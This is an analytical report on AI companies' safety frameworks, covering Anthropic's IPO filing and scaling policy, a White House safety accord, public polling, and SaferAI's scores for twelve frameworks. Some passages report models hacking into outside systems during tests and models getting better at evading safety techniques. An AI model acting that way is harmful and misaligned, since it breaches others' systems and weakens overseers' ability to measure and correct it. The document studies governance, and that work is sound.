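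Anthropic's S-1 is one of two documents in which investors can read how the company decides whether to release a model. According to Sharma, it describes how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyses each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case, and may delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight. This process is looser than an if-then commitment, because no test result obliges Anthropic to delay, restrict or withhold a model.

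The Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, is more specific about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and can go ahead. But if their case rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it. Sharma calls these safeguards substantive but asks how the company would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. Another weakness is that the rules can change. The latest version had taken effect less than four months before the filing, and a shareholder who invests because of the approval rule can't count on the next version keeping it.

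The bleakest part of Anthropic's S-1 is the list of risk factors, which describes what could go wrong for shareholders. Companies have a legal motive to be thorough, because investors who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company had disclosed. Anthropic's list runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. The company says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own staff share this concern. It says its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misbehaving models could undermine that work. It also says its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

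One of these warnings bears directly on the safety framework. Anthropic says its success depends in large part on building the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic pledged to pause if this happened. In the risk factors, it lists the same problem as a risk for shareholders to consider. The two positions are compatible, since a company can intend to hold back and still warn that it might fail to. Anthropic does tell investors that it may delay or withhold models, but that is a much weaker assurance than the original pledge.

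Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic's IPO filing was alarming or reassuring. Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings and considered the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote so much about risks to shareholders and so little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. All three could be right, because a long list of dangers can be frightening and protects the company from lawsuits, but doesn't commit it to spend anything on preventing them.

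Critics can therefore argue that the prospectus sells a safety mission without binding the company to much. Mowshowitz's reading supports them, since on that reading Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz also says Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Automated AI research is one of the dangers that companies most often list in their safety frameworks, so Anthropic is telling investors that its success depends on something the industry's own policies treat as a threat.

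The best reply to the claim that Anthropic's interest in safety is only a sales pitch is that the company has already lost business over its principles and warned investors that it could lose more. Being a public benefit corporation may also make its shares less attractive, since shareholders generally dislike that structure, which gives the board more power at their expense. The warning alone is weak evidence, because leaving a fight with the Pentagon out of a prospectus would invite lawsuits. The lost business is stronger evidence, though it does nothing to make the framework more binding.

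Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the safety structure. To sue over the terms of the trust, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of a defined class of voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the case. Anthropic reportedly hoped for a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a tenth of the whole company would be worth $200 billion. The threshold would be lower than that because some shares don't count towards it, but few investors could come close to it. Shareholders have other legal remedies, and the founders' company and the trustees can also enforce the terms.

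Sharma suggests a more practical test that investors can ask for. Before a board approves a launch, the finance chief should work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer contracts, cash and executives' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the power to pause isn't worth much. Anthropic would probably pass for now. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 11%, which implies costs of roughly $15 billion on revenue of $16.8 billion. A quarter without revenue would use up about a ninth of the cash, and a delayed launch wouldn't stop the company from selling its existing models. A long slowdown would be more dangerous, because Anthropic has promised to spend at least $750 billion on computing, some of it regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements.

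At least one institutional investor has asked for more safety. In October 2026 Mark Levine, the New York City Comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its plans to go public until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He argued partly on financial grounds, saying that a catastrophic accident after the listing could badly damage the share price. Levine oversees a pension system with $330 billion in assets and more than 750,000 beneficiaries, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). However, the city funds' stake in Anthropic is about $7 million, or roughly 0.002% of those assets, according to 方 (2026) in *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險*. Levine is also an elected politician and may have been speaking to voters as well as to the company.

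Levine's request concerned the company's governance and conduct, so a better-written framework would not have satisfied it. In the same week, Anthropic announced that it had given METR "employee-level access" to assess the risks of its models. That access is more useful to an investor than another policy document because it lets an outside group examine the risks directly, although METR has prior ties to Anthropic, having advised it on its first framework. Anthropic didn't pause its plans and published the S-1 about ten days later.

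Other investors showed no obvious concern about the weaker framework. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped its pledge to pause, and another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in May. The timing can't show that investors asked for the change, and the company's rapid growth is enough to explain the higher valuation. But a pledge to pause could require the company to give up revenue, so investors interested only in returns may have welcomed its removal.

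## Do safety frameworks help companies recruit staff and win public trust?

AI researchers can judge a safety framework better than most customers or investors can, because they understand the technical parts and see from inside whether the company keeps its promises. Many could also find another well-paid job if it doesn't. If a good framework can improve a company's reputation, it should do so most easily among these researchers.

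### Recruitment and retention

AI companies mention safety when they recruit. Anthropic's job advertisements describe its mission as building AI that is reliable and good for society. A framework can also create jobs, though few jobs at an AI company depend on one. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to run its Preparedness Framework, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

The best-known figures on moves between companies come from the venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic kept 80% of its hires for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

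Anthropic's pledge to pause was still in force at the time, so these numbers fit the idea that a strict framework attracts people, but they fit other explanations just as well. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, and Google DeepMind kept almost as many of its hires as Anthropic did. SignalFire itself credited the autonomy and flexible working that Anthropic gave staff, and Claude's popularity with developers. People also like to join a company whose shares are rising quickly.

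Anthropic's reputation for safety also predates its framework. Its founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021, more than two years before they published a Responsible Scaling Policy, so the early recruits must have joined for other reasons.

Some people have publicly explained why they left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led its research on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI had published its safety framework five months earlier, but this evidently did not reassure him. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment and hands-on technical work, then left Anthropic after about six months. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability.

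All three cared about how a company would behave, and Leike complained that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Neither Leike nor Schulman mentioned Anthropic's framework when announcing his move. There is decent evidence that a reputation for safety attracts some researchers and that losing it drives some away, but none of this is evidence that the framework has either effect. Anthropic could look into this by comparing accepted job offers and resignations before and after it dropped the pledge to pause, though it would have to allow for its share price, which was climbing steeply.

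### The White House commitment

Most people don't read safety frameworks, so companies have to reach the public with something shorter. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page safety pledge at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

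Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The fullest account of what they agreed to is by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
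2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all these reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The hacking clause came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI admitted that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four points into law might eventually make sense.

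The outside auditor is the most useful part, given that Bengio and colleagues had found no standard external audit of companies' frameworks. But none of the four points sets a capability threshold or a condition for holding a model back. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models for biological risks, and that the monitoring works well, even if nobody has agreed on a level of risk at which the company must stop selling a model. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of these things in some form, or had previously committed to them.

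Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it had no stated penalty. Safety advocates replied that morally binding is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch people who misuse AI. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually acts against companies for deceiving consumers.

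A promise to Trump may still have some force, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had already shown the signers that displeasing him could be expensive. But such a penalty depends on what the president happens to want, and on the day of the signing he promised that the government would neither limit AI development nor support calls for "guardrails".

Supporters mostly praised the pledge as a beginning. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the pledge balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety.

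Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks. Amodei, who signed the pledge, called it "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

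The pledge has since become more specific. In December the White House announced that the companies would hire their outside auditors by the 31st, and the six companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Outsiders can check whether a company has met a deadline, which they couldn't do with the original page. They will learn much less from the hiring of an auditor than from what the auditor is allowed to examine and publish.

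### What a signed pledge is good for

Zuckerberg told reporters the purpose was to give "the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). That aim is legitimate if the confidence is deserved, but a company engaged in safety-washing would want the same thing.

Opponents of a law can point to a pledge as an alternative. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as a claim that the job was done. Duball describes the pledge as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. After the same meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete"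 the legislative proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI.

The pledge looks like the steering of regulators that Yew and Judge described. But Congress was at an impasse before anyone signed it, so it can't have stopped a law that was about to pass. Not all the signers were trying to avoid a law, either. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that two weeks earlier, OpenAI had backed a bipartisan House bill that would require leading AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. A company trying only to prevent regulation would be unlikely to do that, unless it expected the bill to fail or to hurt its rivals more.

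The press gave the signers some of the credit they wanted. *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, presented the pledge as a way to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly. Other coverage was less favourable. The Associated Press put "self-police" in quotation marks, and Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

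Politicians can also benefit from a pledge. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting, held about five weeks before the midterm elections, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump therefore had his own reasons to present the promises as a success, which makes him a poor judge of whether the companies keep them.

### Whether the public is convinced

Three polls from the weeks around the signing suggest that the companies are far from winning public trust. They are a Reuters/Ipsos survey, covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026); Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and an AP-NORC poll, covered in Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

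| Poll, with date of publication | Subject | US adults' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried about this |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI down | 86% support, 9% oppose |
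| AP-NORC, 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, 8 October | Trump's handling of AI | 67% disapprove |

None of these poll questions is about safety frameworks or the White House pledge. Someone could distrust Sam Altman and still believe a promise that an auditor had checked. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac also published their polls too early to measure any effect of the signing, and AP-NORC's single measurement can't show whether opinion had changed.

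The polls show that the public still doesn't trust the industry after three years of published frameworks. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose slightly in a month, from 36% to 39%. Trust might be even lower without the frameworks, and the polls were taken during a run of alarming hacking incidents. But most people have probably never heard of a capability threshold, so the frameworks are unlikely to have won them over.

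The charge of safety-washing is therefore weak if it means that companies have fooled voters, but stronger if it means that they have given officials a reason to delay legislation. An official can accept a voluntary pledge in place of a law whether or not the public believes in the pledge. Quinnipiac's respondents favored required standards, which the White House pledge left out, by more than nine to one.

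### Whether staff and attention reduce risk anyway

Defenders can grant that companies use safety to recruit and to look good, and still argue that this is useful. A company with a reputation for safety attracts employees who care about it, do research that makes models safer, and object when managers cut corners. Publicity also makes a broken promise more likely to be noticed and more embarrassing.

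On the day of the White House signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before the company's models broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. According to Duball's summary of the report, which drew on company emails, executives had called for faster testing, and the models did not get adequate security checks. The staff had foreseen the danger, as the defenders would predict, but their warnings made no difference because the executives made the decision.

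That is only one case, and reporters are much more likely to hear about a warning that managers ignored than one they acted on. OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before. Safety-minded staff may prevent several accidents for each one they fail to prevent, but outsiders can't tell. The case does show that hiring such people isn't enough unless they can delay a release or take their concerns to someone who can.

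When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry's total number of safety researchers stays the same and OpenAI has one fewer. The move reduces overall risk only if the researcher gets more done at Anthropic, or if OpenAI improves its conduct to keep its remaining researchers. If a recruit would otherwise have worked for a regulator or an independent testing group, the public loses some of the benefit of their work. Vaintrob also warned that if a company's reputation is undeserved, people are choosing where to work based on a false picture of the company.

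Public attention has a better record, at least in producing written commitments. People were alarmed when companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, and within weeks six chief executives and presidents had signed a document with a clause about hacking. Two months later they had a deadline for hiring auditors. They probably would not have moved so fast without public attention.

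The pledge risks using up the attention that produced it, much as Westphal and Zajac found that symbolic pay plans made more substantial reforms less likely. Whether that happens will depend a lot on the auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht two weeks before the signing that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wanted measurement standards, clear responsibilities, an obligation to fix deficiencies, and a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails a check. Without these, she feared, the evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise".

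The White House pledge meets some of these conditions. The companies have promised to fix the problems they identify and to work on common standards, and the board committee makes it clearer who is responsible. But the auditors report to that committee, which consists of the company's own directors, and none of the four points requires anyone to tell a regulator or the public about a failed check.

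## Do the names of the frameworks promise more than the texts?

Anthropic called its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making AI models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power. Critics have complained since 2023 that the name implies the company is acting responsibly before anyone has examined its work.

### Where the names came from

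Anthropic took the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" from a framework that the AI researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now METR, were developing in 2023. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic defined scaling as any general increase in the capabilities and intelligence of AI systems, whether from more computing power or better algorithms.

The UK government used a variant, "responsible capability scaling", around its AI Safety Summit that November. The extra word changed little, because Anthropic's definition was already about capability. In its reply to the government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the pledge to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

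The name "responsible scaling policy" didn't spread much further. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024 promised a "safety framework", and California's law requires a "frontier AI framework". Even METR now calls these documents "frontier AI safety policies". Of the twelve companies that had such a policy by December 2025, only Anthropic used "responsible" or "scaling" in the title. METR also recorded which of the twelve set conditions for halting a release or development.

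| Company | Title of its framework | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes |
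| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | No |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | No |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | No |

The frameworks' titles are a poor guide to their contents. Four companies use "safety" in their titles, but two of them, Naver and Amazon, set no conditions for halting development. NVIDIA's title suggests a document about measurement, yet NVIDIA does set such conditions. Twelve documents are too few to prove a pattern, though.

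The other names are slanted too. "Preparedness" and "readiness" suggest that very powerful AI is inevitable and that the company's job is to be ready for it. "Risk management" suggests that the risk is manageable. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage that risk.

### The dispute over "responsible scaling"

The most detailed criticism of the name appeared in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), which Siméon Campos posted online a month after Anthropic published its policy. Campos, who was working on AI standards for European and international bodies, argued that calling such a policy "responsible" claims a result that the policy cannot demonstrate.

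American nuclear regulators require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Anthropic gave no comparable number. It wrote that a model at level 3 of its scale was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, and Campos pointed out that it makes a huge difference whether this means 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

Campos asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers for the yearly chance that a level 3 model would cause human extinction, and got estimates above 1% and as high as 5%. Campos wrote that at 1%, the honest name would be "catastrophic scaling". These were guesses from people Campos knew, so they are poor evidence about the risk. But Anthropic couldn't use its policy to refute them, because the policy didn't include an estimate.

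Campos objected to the word "scaling" because it implies the result of the safety tests before anyone has run them. If the tests show that nobody knows how to make the next model safe, the company should stop scaling, but the name makes stopping sound like a failure of the plan. Campos expected policymakers to miss the difference between a strict policy and a weak one, because it lay in the details, and to conclude that AI companies could have both safety and rapid progress.

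Campos proposed renaming the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each would open with a warning that the company couldn't show its measures were sufficient, and that governments shouldn't adopt them as public policy. Campos also wanted an independent panel to publicly estimate how likely it was that a foreign state would steal a level 3 model, or that the model would cause a catastrophe. Publishing such an estimate would at least help readers judge whether a company's policy deserved the word "responsible".

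Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, had already defended the idea in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023). He argued that people campaigning for a pause lacked a coherent proposal and that good responsible scaling policies would provide one, because a company that has to pass a test before it continues will pause whenever it fails.

Hubinger also replied beneath Campos's post, agreeing that the existing policies were insufficient. But Hubinger thought what mattered was whether writing such policies into law would make stronger laws easier to pass later, and expected that it would, because AI's growing economic impact would keep giving lawmakers new opportunities to legislate.

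California and New York built laws on the companies' frameworks, as Hubinger hoped. But California lets each company define its own thresholds, which is close to what Campos feared. The name had little to do with either outcome, since California's lawmakers didn't use it.

Two of the people behind responsible scaling policies didn't take continued scaling for granted. Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023) proposes a pause that would end only when developers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume after that step. Karnofsky thought it plausible that the right sequence of pauses and small steps could last for decades. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argued that even an early policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely, but that voluntary policies couldn't replace regulation. These texts are good evidence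 against the suspicion that the idea hid a plan to race ahead, but they are less useful to an official who has seen only the words "responsible scaling".

According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. By Anthropic's own definition, however, a company can still be scaling while it holds back its models, because it can keep making them more capable in private.

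### Does the label matter?

A reader could reasonably care more about a framework's clauses than its name. One commenter on *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post about the 2024 pledge, took roughly this view, writing "I don't actually care what the name is". The commenter only wanted a specific name for a specific kind of policy, and disliked "responsible" because it implied that such policies were sufficient.

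The same commenter gave the best defence of "scaling", which is that the word shows the policy covers the creation of a model as well as its sale. A company could make many voluntary safety commitments, such as sharing accident reports, without limiting what it builds. On this view, Campos's replacement name would be more accurate about how binding the policy is but less informative about what it covers. The commenter's suggestion, "tiered scaling policy", would avoid both problems, though it would still presuppose some scaling.

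The post itself complains that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks said or whether companies followed them, and mostly repeated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans while other companies didn't. If that is how people talk, labels matter a good deal, because a company gets much of the benefit from having a document with a suitable name. Wasil, another critic, also objected to how advocates presented the policies, but accepted that some of the policies' weaknesses were unavoidable without government action.

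These arguments all rest on experience. Campos cited no study showing that the name changes how readers judge a policy, and the commenters on the Seoul pledge disagreed about how well known the term was. One believed that the vast majority of policymakers had never heard of responsible scaling policies, in which case the name can hardly have misled them. Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which they give officials the same text under two titles, "Responsible Scaling Policy" and "Voluntary Safety Commitments", and ask how likely the company is to stop a dangerous project and whether the country still needs a law.

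### "AI Safety Levels"

Anthropic borrowed the format of America's biosafety levels for laboratories, along with a name that people associate with sealed rooms and strict rules. The comparison is partly fair, since both schemes match stronger precautions to greater danger.

The highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that exist today, whereas Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its own higher levels were for systems nobody had built. It called this "building the airplane while flying it". The company described levels 1 to 3, starting with harmless systems such as a chess program, and promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online discussion, called the result "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

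In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, explaining that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. That is probably true, but it is also a reason to doubt that the comparison with biosafety levels ever fitted.

A numbered level also looks like a measurement. Under the 2023 policy, a model could reach level 3 by passing at least half of a set of tests of whether it could operate on its own, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. *Responsible Scaling*, in which the think tank IAPS compares the policy with the UK government's recommended practices, argues that such a score is hard to translate into a risk to society. IAPS preferred limits such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. The public could judge that limit more easily, but testers would find it very hard to tell 0.01 from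 0.02.

The numbers were confusing in another way, because Anthropic applied them to both models and safeguards. A higher number meant a more dangerous model but stronger safeguards. A headline announcing that a company had reached "AI Safety Level 3" could sound like an achievement when the news was that its model had become more dangerous. Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards in October 2024, and now uses it only for those already in place.

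### Commitments, goals and recommendations

In the current version of its policy, Anthropic uses "commitment", "goal" and "recommendation" for quite different things, but ordinary readers might take all three to mean that a company plans to do something.

| Word | What it covers | What Anthropic takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Mainly procedures, such as a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy | To do it, for as long as the policy stands |
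| Roadmap | A document listing planned safety work | To keep one, and publish a redacted version |
| Goal | The individual projects on the roadmap | To try, and to grade its own progress in public |
| Recommendation | Safeguards that the whole industry should have | To promote them, without a promise to follow them alone |

Anthropic commits to having a roadmap but not to meeting the goals in it, which it describes as "not hard commitments." It says it will try not to weaken the goals merely because it can't meet them.

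A promise made in soft terms can still be useful. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met the goal early, on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of outside attempts. Anthropic judged its own result and had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of meeting, but the goal did have a deadline and a test. The company had withdrawn its much grander commitment to pause within a week of setting this goal.

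A strong word can also describe a weak requirement. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge made a "commitment" to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics help to assess their risks. A company could meet that commitment by saying that outsiders don't help. But the companies also promised in the same pledge not to develop a model at all if safeguards can't keep its risks below their thresholds, so the word "commitment" doesn't show which clauses are strong.

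### One title, two promises

Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, and its safeguards aren't ready. Somebody who knows only the title "Responsible Scaling Policy" would expect the policy to require the same response whatever the year.

Under the 2023 text, Anthropic had to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until its safeguards caught up. The main exception was a limited version of ARC Evals' suggested exemption for developers facing dangerous rivals. The policy's title understated this commitment because it didn't mention a pause.

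Under the 2026 text, the response depends on the competition:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
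- If a careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A pause would also cost it the most business in the third case, so a promise would be most valuable there, but the text now promises less in that case than the title does.

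Anthropic is open about this in the document itself. In the 2025 version, it introduced the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In the current version, it describes the policy as a "voluntary framework". The policy page on Anthropic's website still has the title "Responsible Scaling Policy", but the company has changed the line under it. In May 2026 that line was about "securing against emerging threats". By December it was "A voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", which is close to the label Campos asked for in 2023.

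## How much do the published texts commit companies to?

Siméon Campos, who wanted such policies labelled as voluntary, later helped write a guide to risk management for AI companies, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, turned the guide into a scoring scheme and applied it to all twelve published frameworks in a December 2025 study, which it revised in 2026. Four researchers read over 100 pages of company policy and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain their scores. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median score was 18%.

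### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. The groups cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable and measures it, how it reduces risks, and who makes and checks the decisions. On each criterion, a company got 0% if it didn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard.

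SaferAI scored companies higher for writing "we will" than for writing "we may consider", which is discretionary language that leaves a company free not to act. For example, G42 promised "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" and got 90% on outside audits. Google DeepMind said only that it might involve outside experts, and got 10%. SaferAI argues that a framework should settle what a company will do before a dangerous model exists, while staff, regulators and the public can still object.

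The total scores are a poor guide to whether a company would halt development. SaferAI gives a policy on halting development only 3.25% of the total weight, less than the 5% it gives a process for discovering unknown risks. Anthropic scored 50% for its halting policy, and a zero would have lowered its total only from 34% to about 33%. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which still contained the pledge to pause, so the 34% doesn't apply to the version now in force.

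SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third in SaferAI's ranking. SaferAI disclosed this, and its help may simply have made the framework better, but a framework written with the rater's advice is likely to fit the rater's criteria.

SaferAI based these scores on what companies wrote, so a high score is no evidence that a company follows its own text. The scores are easy to mistake for a measure of conduct. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news item on an earlier round of the ratings, explained, for example, that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion.

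### The scores

| Company | Total | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Setting and measuring acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
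| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of every company combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little, because SaferAI's researchers often had to judge whether a passage deserved 25% or 50%. The gap between those two companies and most of the others is harder to attribute to such judgments.

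SaferAI calculated the last row by combining the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of those provisions come from companies that few people associate with AI safety. Amazon names the encryption standards it uses, Naver gives its board or a board-level risk committee the final decision on risks, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

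SaferAI suggests that the leading developers could learn from these companies, but also that a company further behind may find ambitious promises easier to publish. A promise about dangerous models restricts a company very little if it doesn't expect to build one soon. The scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The combined score is much higher for governance (75%) than for setting and measuring acceptable risk (39%). Some ways of measuring AI risk may not exist yet, which is a reasonable excuse for weak measurement. But banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could copy them, so there is no such excuse for lacking a risk committee of senior managers, which only G42 clearly described.

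### Limits without numbers

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve companies stated a tolerance that combined the size of a harm with its probability.

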